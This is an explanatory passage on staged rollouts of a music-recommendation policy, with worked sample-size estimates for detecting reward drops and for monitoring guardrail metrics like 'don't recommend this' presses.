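A staged release limits the damage from a policy that passes its offline test by mistake. The company sends a small share of traffic to the new policy and increases the share if the results are good. Suppose the music service has 100,000 visits a day and the new policy has a true reward of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A full release would lose 10,000 streams a day, while a release to 1% of visits would lose 100. With the 1% release, the service would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with an ordinary 5% test after about 150 visits, which takes less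 than four hours. Detecting a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 with the same probability would take about 15,000 visits, or 15 days.

The company can also set guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the reward improves. For the music service, one such metric could be the share of visits in which a listener presses "don't recommend this". If the usual rate is 1 in 1,000, detecting an increase to 2 in 1,000 would take about 8,000 visits, or eight days at 1% of traffic.
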